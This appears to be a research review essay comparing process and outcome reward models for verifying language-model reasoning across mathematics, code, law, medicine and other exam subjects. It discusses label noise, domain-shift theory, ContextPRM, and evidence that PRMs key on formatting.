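*VersaPRM*'s developers didn't train an ORM for comparison, so its gains across 14 subjects may have come from the extra subjects rather than the step labels. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. Across the 14 subjects, their ORM did about as well as their PRM, and their best verifier was trained without step labels.

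### Four verifiers, one protocol

Lee and colleagues trained an ORM and a PRM in two forms each, all from the same backbone. The discriminative PRM uses minimum aggregation. The generative ORM writes a check of the whole solution and ends with "Yes" or "No". The generative PRM, which follows the ThinkPRM recipe, gives a verdict on each step, stops at the first wrong one and then gives an overall "Yes" or "No". A generative verifier's score for a solution x is the probability of "Yes", averaged over M separate checks:

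$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{p_j(\text{Yes})}{p_j(\text{Yes}) + p_j(\text{No})}$$

M was 16 in mathematics and 10 in the multi-subject tests.

As with ThinkPRM, QwQ generated the training checks, and the team kept only those that agreed with the labels. Checks for the generative ORM had to reach the right overall verdict, while those for the generative PRM had to match every step label up to the first error.

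An overall verdict can approve a solution that contains a false statement, as one of the training examples shows. A shopper sees a display case about to fall on a stranger and does nothing, and the question is whether she had a duty to act. The solution rejects one option on the grounds that Good Samaritan laws protect people from liability for failing to help, but these laws protect people who do help. QwQ's check describes the law correctly, approves the solution's version anyway and ends with "Yes". The final answer was right, so the check went into the generative ORM's training set. A careful step labeller would have marked the false statement as an error.

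In mathematics, all four verifiers learned from PRM800K's human labels. The discriminative PRM was better than the discriminative ORM at choosing among 16 solutions to each GSM8K or MATH problem, and with the smallest backbone (1.5 billion parameters) the ORM did worse than majority voting. The generative verifiers beat the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM. However, the math ORMs learned to predict whether a human had approved every step, not whether the final answer was right. The discriminative PRM's advantage over the ORM therefore shows the value of knowing where an error is, but it is little evidence of how human step labels compare with final-answer labels.

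The team used *VersaPRM*'s training solutions and step labels for the multi-subject test. Here the ORMs did learn from final answers. The table shows the percentage of 2,063 MMLU-Pro questions answered correctly when verifiers built on a 14-billion-parameter model chose among 16 solutions.

| Generator | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
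|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 |

The generative ORM performed best with every generator, beating the next best verifier by 2 to 4 points in most cases and by 5 with Llama-3.1-8B. It is also slower, taking about 0.057 seconds per solution compared with 0.0005 for either discriminative verifier.

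Lee and colleagues describe the generative PRM as uncompetitive, which fits their results only for small pools of candidates. It averaged 1.3 points less than the discriminative PRM with four solutions to choose from, but had caught up with 16.

### Medicine, law and training on one subject

The team also tested the MMLU-Pro verifiers on other exams without retraining them. The generative ORM did best on GPQA-Diamond, the science test. On MedQA (medicine) and LEXam (law), both generative verifiers clearly beat both discriminative ones. The generative ORM beat the generative PRM on solutions from SmolLM3-3B, and the two were about equal on solutions from Gemma-2-9B. These medical and legal results cover only those two generators, because the others did very badly on the exams, even compared with random guessing.

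Another experiment bears more directly on transfer. Lee and colleagues trained each verifier on a single MMLU-Pro subject and tested it on the same subject. The discriminative verifiers did much worse than when trained on all 14 subjects, while the generative ones did only slightly worse or even improved.

Labels from other subjects therefore seem to help discriminative verifiers, but the all-subject training set is also far larger. It has 84,098 solutions, compared with 7,806 for law and 1,275 for history. Training on a mixed-subject set the same size as a single-subject one would separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The discriminative ORM lost slightly more than the PRM, probably because it has only one label per solution to learn from. Step labels may therefore still help where solutions are scarce.

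### Do PRMs reject solutions that recover?

Lee and colleagues argue that the first-error rule teaches PRMs to reject solutions that make a mistake and then fix it. They tested this on the about 520 ProcessBench solutions (15.3% of the benchmark) that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. Both PRMs did particularly badly on these. Increasing the backbone from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse.

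Accepting is always correct on this subset, so a verifier that accepted everything would score perfectly. To check that the ORMs weren't only recognising right answers, the team replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' scores fell sharply, so the ORMs were using the steps.

But a right answer after a wrong step isn't necessarily a recovery. The solver who divides x² = 4x by x gets the right answer, 4, without noticing or repairing the mistake. The test counts that solution as a recovery and treats a PRM as mistaken for rejecting it, even though the PRM is right by the standard of validity.

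Even models that reflect at length may rarely recover from their errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that their reflections mostly confirm the first answer instead of correcting it, and *FoE* (2026) found that self-reflection removes very few errors.

The discriminative PRM's results also count against this explanation. If one low score were lowering the ratings of many solutions that later recovered, averaging the step scores or using only the last one should have helped, but taking the minimum beat both with all five generators. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the PRM wasn't trained on steps after an error and its scores for those steps may be unreliable.

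Some developers have changed the labels to account for solutions that recover from an error. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) label both where an error spreads and where it stops affecting the reasoning, so steps after a correction can count as correct. They used a language model to label 1.7 million samples and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on them. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), the judge marks a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to repair it.

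The two rules are compatible, since a mistake can stay labelled wrong while the steps after its repair are labelled right. But minimum aggregation would still give the repaired solution a low score, so better labels would also need a different way to combine step scores. In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) give later steps more weight when they train models on reading comprehension and medical questions. They call this a "grace period" for early missteps. Their method rewards a step for making the rest of a reference solution more probable, so it needs no trained PRM.

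### Do errors build up with length?

A longer solution gives a PRM more chances to reject a correct step. If a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps and these mistakes are independent, a correct solution of T steps passes with probability 0.98^T, which is 82% for 10 steps and 36% for 50.

Lee and colleagues prove a more general result for PRMs that multiply their step scores. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so on a log scale the errors in the step scores add up. They assume that each step contributes an average variance of at least σ², that errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and that the covariance between closer errors is never below −ρ. The expected squared log-error then satisfies

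$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_{\text{PRM}}^2\big] \;\ge\; (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

The bound grows with length when σ² > 2kρ. For a generative PRM, sampling the written checks adds variance τ² per step, which raises the bound to (σ² + τ² − 2kρ)T. For an ORM, the expected squared log-error stays below a constant at any length.

If the errors are unbiased and uncorrelated, with σ = 0.1, the PRM's estimate of a solution's chance of being right is typically off by a factor of about 1.4 after 10 steps and 2 after 50.

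The contrast with ORMs comes largely from the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the variance of an ORM's error stays below a fixed limit at every length, although long solutions could easily be harder for ORMs too. It also assumes that a correct final step means every earlier step was correct, which excludes the recovered errors in the team's other explanation. The proof also covers multiplied scores, while the main experiments with discriminative PRMs use the minimum score.

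The experiments only partly support the length explanation. When the verifiers classified final answers as right or wrong, both PRMs fell behind the ORMs as solutions got longer. For answer selection, the team correlated each verifier's gain over majority voting with the average solution length in each subject.

| Verifier | Correlation between gain and length |
|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | 0.316 |
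| Discriminative PRM | −0.058 |
| Generative ORM | 0.399 |
| Generative PRM | −0.608 |

With 14 subjects, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Only the generative PRM's correlation does. The discriminative PRM's gain barely varied with length, contrary to what one would expect from the theorem.

However, many of the solutions were short. Five of the eight length groups in the analysis cover solutions of six steps or fewer. The problem could be much worse for reasoning models that write hundreds of steps.

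### Noisy labels and lost training examples

Lee and colleagues also blame errors in the step labels. When they randomly flipped some of PRM800K's human labels, the discriminative PRM got much worse, while the generative PRM declined less. *VersaPRM*'s step labels contain many errors, so noise probably hurt the discriminative PRM in the multi-subject test. The ORMs had nearly perfect labels because a script can check multiple-choice answers.

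The team recommends ORMs when labels are noisy, but the noise experiment covered only PRMs. In open-ended work, where no script can check the answer, outcome labels could be as unreliable as step labels.

The suspected cause for the generative PRM is the filter on its training data. Checks of longer solutions contain more step verdicts that can disagree with the labels, so the filter discards them more often. It kept 28.0% of the PRM's checks overall and 13.5% in engineering, compared with 51.1% overall for the generative ORM.

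The team measured the mismatch between training and test solution lengths with the Wasserstein distance, which here is roughly the number of steps the average solution would have to gain or lose for the lengths to match. It was 3.1 for the generative PRM and 0.5 for the generative ORM. The generative PRM also gained less in subjects with a larger mismatch (a correlation of −0.625).

In a direct test of this explanation, a looser filter kept 45.5% of the checks and reduced the distance to 2.0. Accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, still more than 5 points below the generative ORM. The mismatch in length and the shortage of training examples therefore seem to explain little of that gap, unless the remaining mismatch or shortage caused most of the harm.

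### Step labels, or cheap step labels?

For discriminative verifiers, the evidence suggests that poor labels are the problem. The PRM beat the ORM with human labels in mathematics and tied with it on a language model's labels. When Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the multi-subject data, which replaced about 60% of the step labels, the PRM's accuracy with 16 candidates rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the ORM. The improvement is small, and the team got nearly half as much from doubling the rank of the PRM's adapter (the small set of extra weights they trained).

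*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) also obtains exact step labels cheaply, by deriving them from planning problems written in a formal language. Adding these labels to mathematical training data raised ProcessBench results by 13.4% on average. The improvement was consistently larger for PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels, as we would expect if noise in those labels had limited the PRMs. However, ProcessBench tests only mathematics.

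Label quality explains the generative results less well. The generative ORM was usually ahead in mathematics too, where humans provided the labels, and the generative PRM tolerated label noise. The difference may come from how the two models check solutions. The generative ORM can continue past a doubtful step and judge the complete argument, whereas the generative PRM has to stop at the first step it rejects. The generative ORM's success isn't evidence against checking steps, because it is prompted to verify the solution step by step, even though its training label covers only the whole solution.

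The tests also favour ORMs, because they all check whether the final answer is right and none requires a verifier to find the error. A verifier that accepted the shopper solution would get full credit, although a law student who relied on that solution would learn something false about Good Samaritan laws.

Training a model for right answers may weaken its ability to judge reasoning. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) had models judge their own solutions, either from the final answer alone or from the full chain of thought. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks tended to improve judgments of the answer but could worsen judgments of the full reasoning.

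Outside exams, outcome labels can be as hard to get as step labels. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that medical outcomes are delayed and have many causes, financial returns take time, and laboratory tests are expensive. It argues that step supervision is often the main training signal in these fields, and that a right answer from flawed reasoning can still harm a patient. Outcome labels are easier to get for multiple-choice questions, which supply an exact answer to check each solution against.

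Lee and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. They trained adapters instead of all the weights, used no reinforcement learning and gave the verifiers no tools. A verifier that could look up the law might catch the wrong time limit in the California contract case.

Other researchers train models to score steps using outcomes, so they don't need step labels but can still score unfinished solutions. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a model to identify the steps at fault from labels on whole solutions. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) makes each step's reward depend on the earlier steps and uses the rules of conditional probability to link it to the final result. It reports better results than its baselines in best-of-N, search and reinforcement learning, and scores that are easier to compare between solutions.

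### Training on coherence

In *ContextPRM*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to make step supervision more general. They argue that PRMs transfer poorly because they learn facts and methods from particular subjects. They want their PRM to learn whether each step connects logically to the one before it, which should matter in any subject.

They start from LlamaPRM800K and reuse *VersaPRM*'s solutions, but change both the input and the labels. Instead of the whole prefix, ContextPRM reads only the question Q, the previous step and the current step, and minimises

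$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{CE}\big(f(Q, S_{i-1}, S_i),\, c_i\big)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss, f is the PRM, $S_i$ is step i of k and $c_i$ is its coherence label. For the first step, the question takes the place of the previous step. GPT-4o mini marks a step as bad if it contains a factual or calculation error, misreads the problem, commits a logical fallacy or goes off course. Every step after the first bad one is automatically marked bad too.

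The new labels place the first error earlier in 42.8% of all solutions and mark an error in 24.7% of the solutions previously labelled error-free. Zhang and colleagues regard the new labels as more precise, but the comparison shows only that they differ from the old ones. The labelling model also changed along with the criteria.

When used to choose answers by weighted voting, ContextPRM beat majority voting by an average of 6.5 points in the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, compared with 2.2 for *VersaPRM* and 0.5 for math PRMs. With best-of-N, ContextPRM gained 6.3 points.

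Most of the improvement needed both changes. In those nine subjects, the new input alone added 1.07 points over *VersaPRM* and the new labels alone added 0.84, but together they added 4.3. In mathematics, the full method scored 2.2 points lower than *VersaPRM*.

ContextPRM probably did not learn coherence in place of facts. One of the team's examples asks which vitamin the body needs for a process that breaks down fatty acids, and the answer is riboflavin. A solution defines the process correctly but then claims that biotin is crucial for it. ContextPRM scored that step 0.01, while *VersaPRM* scored it 0.98. Nothing in the previous step contradicts the claim, so ContextPRM must have used knowledge of biochemistry.

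The single-subject experiments are better evidence that some general skill transfers. The preprint *ContextPRM* (2025) reports average gains across subjects of 3.6 points after training only on psychology, 3.4 on philosophy, 2.9 on health, 1.7 on physics and 1.2 on history. The team attributes the differences to how much logic each subject involves. History's small gain could reflect its small training set of 1,275 solutions, but physics had more than twice as many solutions as philosophy and still produced a smaller gain.

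The ContextPRM preprint came out before Lee and colleagues' work and doesn't answer it. It again lacks a control ORM trained on the same solutions and backbone. ContextPRM also keeps the first-error rule and minimum aggregation, so a solution that recovers from a mistake would still score badly.

An ORM is an especially important control here because ContextPRM may partly work like one. Many of the solutions end with a line such as "The answer is (I)". For that line, ContextPRM's input is the question, one earlier step and the answer, and the line is labelled bad if any earlier step was wrong. Such lines train it to predict whether the answer is right. Under minimum aggregation, a low score on the last line is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Leaving that line out when ranking solutions would show how much of the gain comes from judging the reasoning.

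Newer PRMs leave the same question open. The 4-billion-parameter model in *GPRM* (2026) scored 0.67 on MMLU-Pro, 0.58 on GPQA and 0.65 on MBPP-Plus in a benchmark for reward models. Athene-RM-70B, which scores whole responses, got 0.77, 0.59 and 0.68, but its far greater size could explain its lead. In operations research, *OR-PRM* (Wang et al., 2026) reports best-of-N gains of up to 12.5 points over the base model. That comparison can't show whether an ORM would have done as well.

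## Why does transfer hold in some places and fail in others?

When a PRM moves from algebra to a new domain, the inputs or the labelling rule can change. Under covariate shift, only the inputs change. A solution may be about contracts instead of equations, but a false statement still counts as an error. Under concept shift, the rule changes, so the same kind of step gets a different label. Broader training data can help with covariate shift, but concept shift requires labels that follow the new domain's rule.

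### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on a classifier's error in a domain it wasn't trained on. Call the training domain the source S and the new domain the target T. For any rule h that marks each step right or wrong,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

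- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ are the shares of steps that h gets wrong in the target and in the source.
- $d(S,T)$ measures how far the inputs differ. Take any two rules that training could produce and compare how often they disagree in each domain. The largest gap for any pair, doubled, is d, which runs from 0 to 2. Estimating it takes no labels.
- $\lambda$ is the combined error, source plus target, of the best single rule for both domains.

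(When developers estimate d from a sample, the formula gains a further term that shrinks as the sample grows.)

The proof compares h with the best single rule, h\*. In the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target is at most ½d higher than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the formula.

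Suppose, with invented numbers, that algebra and code contain the same 100 kinds of step, all equally common, and that 20 of them have opposite labels in the two domains. For example, simplifying a − b + b to a is right in algebra but wrong in floating-point code. Both domains have the same inputs, so d is 0. But any rule that labels one of those 20 correctly in algebra labels it incorrectly in code, so λ is 0.20.

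Suppose 80 kinds of step have the same correctness label in algebra and code, and 20 have opposite labels. A process reward model (PRM) trained on algebra, with a 10% error rate there spread evenly across the kinds, mislabels 8 of the 80 in code. It also mislabels 18 of the 20, because it has learned their algebra labels. Training on more algebra labels would remove only the errors among the 80.

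| Error in algebra (%) | Error in code (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 |
| 5 | 23 |
| 0 | 20 |

A PRM can usually detect which domain a step comes from. It could then learn to approve the simplification in algebra and reject it in code, and λ would fall to 0. But if the rules available to the PRM can separate the domains perfectly, ½d rises to 1 and the formula no longer limits the error rate. This is expected, because algebra labels don't show which verdict is right in code. That information has to come from code labels or from the backbone.

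For large language models, then, the formula is no use for predicting error rates, because algebra is so easy to tell apart from contract law. It is more useful for identifying why transfer holds or fails. Ben-David and colleagues expected labelling differences to be small in practice, citing email users, who mostly agree on what counts as spam, but people who label reasoning steps agree much less.

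### Is the contrast between code and law real?

Math PRMs seemed to help with code and not with law, but the two main experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Code (Chen and colleagues) | 14 exam subjects (*VersaPRM*) |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone of the math PRM | Qwen2.5-72B | Several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters |
| Candidates per problem | 4 or 8 | 16 |
| Selection rule | Best-of-N | Weighted voting |
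| Points that voting adds to a single answer | 2.0 | about 7 |
| Points that the math PRM adds to voting | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The 7-point figure comes from Lee and colleagues, who used the same generator on a nearly identical set of questions. The generator's accuracy rose from 50.3% with one answer to 57.5% with a vote over 16 answers. Compared with a single answer, weighted voting with a math PRM therefore gained about 8 points on the exams and best-of-N gained 4.7 on code, which means the ranking of the two domains depends on the baseline.

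How strong voting is also depends on the generator. With Gemma-2-9B, voting over 16 answers added only 2.6 points.

Multiple choice also makes the room for improvement look larger than it is. At least one of the 16 answers was right on 85.9% of the MMLU-Pro questions. These questions have up to ten options, and 16 random guesses among ten would include the right one 81% of the time. Many of the right answers may therefore come with bad reasoning, and a PRM that judges reasoning well would not choose them. A program is much less likely to pass its tests by luck.

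The size of the PRM could also matter. Chen and colleagues found that larger backbones made better math PRMs, with diminishing returns. On code, small math PRMs did poorly in the ThinkPRM experiments but fairly well with diffusion models.

Even so, the failure in law is real. *VersaPRM*, which is about the same size as the math PRMs, gained 7.9 points on the same legal questions, so there was plenty of room to improve. The success on code is less certain because the code PRM used for comparison may have been weak.

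Running Chen and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter math PRM and its untrained backbone on the law questions would show how much of the contrast is due to size. Comparing step verdicts directly would be even better, but the available labels are too noisy to be a good reference. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, even a PRM trained on *VersaPRM*'s own step labels had an F1 of only 49.5 at finding the first error in held-out solutions.

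### Different standards

If conflicting standards were the main obstacle to transfer, transfer should be worst where the standards differ most, and more math labels shouldn't help. Code doesn't fit the first prediction well. A later line of a program can make up for an odd-looking earlier one. Algebra has no real equivalent, yet the math PRM did well at choosing programs. However, it ranked whole programs, so if it wrongly marks down the same sort of line in both good and bad ones, the ranking hardly changes.

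The legal exam questions don't fit either. *VersaPRM* improved results on them with a rubric adapted from PRM800K's, so a standard close to algebra's seems to work on legal exams, although the labelling model also saw the right answers. The math PRMs probably failed there for some other reason.

The best evidence for conflicting standards comes from within mathematics, where the subject stays the same. The verifier in *LeanPRM* learned to flag any unjustified step, so it flagged errors too early on ProcessBench, which doesn't count harmless gaps as errors. Monte Carlo labels can also conflict with one another because they depend on which model continues the solution. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) suggests that a PRM trained on a weak model's attempts will tend to give low scores to steps from which that model couldn't reach the answer.

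Outside mathematics, a conflict is most likely in medicine. Zheng and colleagues defined 14 error types for MedPRMBench, and five of them, including missed safety checks, have no counterpart in PRMBench's taxonomy for mathematics. If a solution recommends a drug without asking about allergies, every sentence in it may still be true and follow from the last. A labeller with PRM800K's instructions could therefore approve all of it, but a physician wouldn't.

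Annotators could test whether a math PRM applies the wrong standard to medicine by labeling the same medical solutions twice, once under PRM800K's instructions and once under clinical ones. If the PRM agreed well with the first set of labels and badly with the second, it would be applying the wrong standard. If it agreed badly with both, something else would be wrong.

### Missing facts

A missing fact raises λ even when both domains use the same labelling rule. If training can't produce a rule that includes California's four-year limit, the best single rule will mislabel a step that depends on it. A math PRM should therefore catch bad inferences in law and biology but miss false statements. A PRM whose backbone has broader knowledge should do better.

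Two of the PRMs in the *VersaPRM* experiments allow a rough test, because both were trained on PRM800K by full fine-tuning. The one built on Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialized for mathematics, gained more in mathematics than the one built on Llama, a general model (4.80 points against 3.00), but less in the nine subjects furthest from mathematics (0.40 against 0.86). This matches the prediction, but the difference in those nine subjects amounts to about six questions out of 1,309.

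Factual knowledge can't fully explain how well process supervision transfers to science. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had people with postgraduate degrees annotate long solutions by reasoning models. In physics, chemistry and biology, 17.3% of the errors were knowledge errors, the same share were reasoning errors, and 20.4% were misunderstandings. The study didn't cover law, where I expect the share of knowledge errors to be higher.

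A PRM may also fail to use a fact it has already learned. ContextPRM and VersaPRM both started from the same math PRM, but only ContextPRM rejected the false claim about biotin. ContextPRM may have learned the biochemistry from its new labels, but it seems at least as likely that the backbone already encoded it and the labels trained the PRM to check for factual errors, which are uncommon in school algebra.

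Adding the missing fact to the PRM's input would distinguish these cases. In the contract example, that could be the text of California's statute. If a math PRM then rejected the six-year limit, it had lacked the fact, but if it still approved the step, it had never learned to compare a step with a source.

A larger test could use the 73,829 flawed steps that *VersaPRM* generated with a language model. The steps contain five types of error, including factual errors, contradictions and non sequiturs. Running a math PRM on each type separately would show whether it misses mainly the factual errors. Someone would have to check a sample by hand first, since the language model may not always have produced the requested error.

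### Formatting instead of reasoning

The PRM may have learned what good solutions in its training data look like, rather than how to judge reasoning. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues this about the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues released. In the paper's mathematics tests, each of seven generators wrote five candidates for every step, and the PRM picked one. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a single unguided attempt.

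| Generator | OlympiadBench | MATH (500 problems) | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +6.4 | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | +7.6 | +14.6 | +5.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | +2.6 | +9.2 | +4.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | +7.8 | +12.0 | +8.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +17.5 | −4.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking) | −2.6 | −1.2 | −4.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.9 | −2.0 | −0.7 |

The last three are reasoning models, which write out long trains of thought before answering. Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the PRM consistently fails to help them. Eight of the nine results support this, but the ninth is the largest gain in the table and brings the average change for reasoning models to about zero. Dontsov and colleagues don't discuss this exception.

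To find out why the PRM performed poorly, the team trained linear probes, which are simple regressions that predict the PRM's final score from its internal activations at each layer. For ordinary solutions, the probes predicted almost nothing in the early layers and improved only in the second half of the network. For reasoning models' solutions, they explained more than 60% of the variance in scores from the second layer on. So for these solutions, something fairly simple about the text already determines much of the score early in the network.

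The team then used sparse autoencoders to look for what that might be. A PRM represents each token as a list of numbers, and each number usually plays a part in representing many different things. A sparse autoencoder turns that list, x, into a much longer list of features, y, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from it as $\hat{x}$. In its standard form, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_i |y_i|$$

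The first part penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Because so few features are active at a time, each tends to stand for something recognisable, such as a bracket or the word "remainder". Dontsov and colleagues enforced sparsity directly, keeping about 60 of 32,768 features active per token.

They looked for features that were much more active on reasoning models' text, scoring each one by

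$$\frac{a_{\text{reasoning}}}{a_{\text{reasoning}} + a_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

where a is the feature's average activation. A score above 0.7 means that the feature is more than twice as active on reasoning models' text. Fifty features passed this test consistently. Ten respond to mathematical content or phrasing, and the other 40 (80%) respond to formatting, such as whitespace, punctuation and special characters.

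Dontsov and colleagues call this direct evidence that the PRM relies on style instead of content, but I think it is much weaker. They chose the 50 features by how well they distinguish the two kinds of text, not by how much they affect the score. Reasoning models format their text differently, so this search would find formatting features even if the PRM's scores didn't depend on them. The 80% describes only those 50 features out of 32,768, not how much of the PRM's judgment depends on formatting.

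Other evidence is mixed on whether PRMs mostly judge wording. *Reward Under Attack* reports that rewording a correct solution barely changes its grade, which would be unlikely if they did. But it also reports that PRMs often miss deliberately corrupted logic and reward answers that only sound careful.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, 2026) traces some of this to the labels. Even a failed solution often has several correct steps before its first error, so correct labels can greatly outnumber wrong ones, and a PRM learns to score any plausible-looking step as correct. *VersaPRM*'s data has the same imbalance, with about 90% of its labelled steps marked correct.

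Some transfer also occurs between texts that look very different. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), training a PRM on synthetic symbolic reasoning raised its average F1 on ProcessBench from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. Shared formatting is unlikely to explain the gain, but the starting score was so low that the model may mainly have learned how to give a verdict.

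The missing experiment is to suppress the 40 features here while the reward model is running, with 40 random features suppressed as a control. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses formatting features this way, after finding them by comparing responses that differ only in format. If suppressing the 40 features made guidance help reasoning models, formatting was the problem. The same intervention on legal solutions would show whether formatting contributes to the failure in law.

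### Solutions with false starts

Reasoning models' solutions differ from PRM800K's in more than formatting. The solutions He and colleagues collected average 4,418 tokens, and annotators judged 27% of the sections redundant and about two-thirds of the reflections useless. If these differences are why PRMs fail on such solutions, which model wrote a solution should matter more than its subject.

The results He and colleagues report for Zhang and colleagues' PRM fit that prediction. It did badly at finding faulty sections even in mathematics, its own subject, with an F1 of 29.6, and only somewhat worse in programming, with 23.8. (The same PRM scores above 70 on ProcessBench, but the two tests calculate F1 differently and use different cutoffs.) *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) likewise finds that existing PRMs are better suited to final responses than to the thinking that precedes them. *Retrieval-Augmented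 Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats unfamiliar steps and unfamiliar questions as separate problems, both arising within mathematics.

In Dontsov and colleagues' experiment, guidance improved DeepSeekMath even though it had been trained with reinforcement learning. The team therefore suspects that the thinking format, not reinforcement learning itself, explains the difference between ordinary and reasoning models. Part of the difference may also be that reasoning models benefit less from extra attempts. Allowing four unguided attempts instead of one, and counting a problem as solved if any of them was right, added 12 points on average for the ordinary models and 7 for the reasoning models. Any selection method therefore had less room to improve the reasoning models' scores, which could explain smaller gains but not losses.

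Unfamiliar solutions can't explain the failure in law. The math PRMs gained almost nothing on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model. *VersaPRM* still slightly outperformed majority voting when DeepSeek-R1 generated the solutions to the law questions. On code, the math PRM also beat voting by about a point with QwQ, a reasoning model.

Whether a false start counts as a mistake also depends on the labelling standard. If a model writes "Try x = 5", finds that it doesn't work and tries something else, Uesato and colleagues' rule would count the first line as a mistake, while Monte Carlo labelling might well mark it correct.

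Editing the solutions would separate the effects of false starts and formatting. One version would keep every step but use the plain layout of PRM800K. Another would keep the original layout but leave out the abandoned attempts. If the PRM found errors better in the first version than in the original solutions, formatting was the obstacle. If it improved only on the second version, the false starts were the obstacle.
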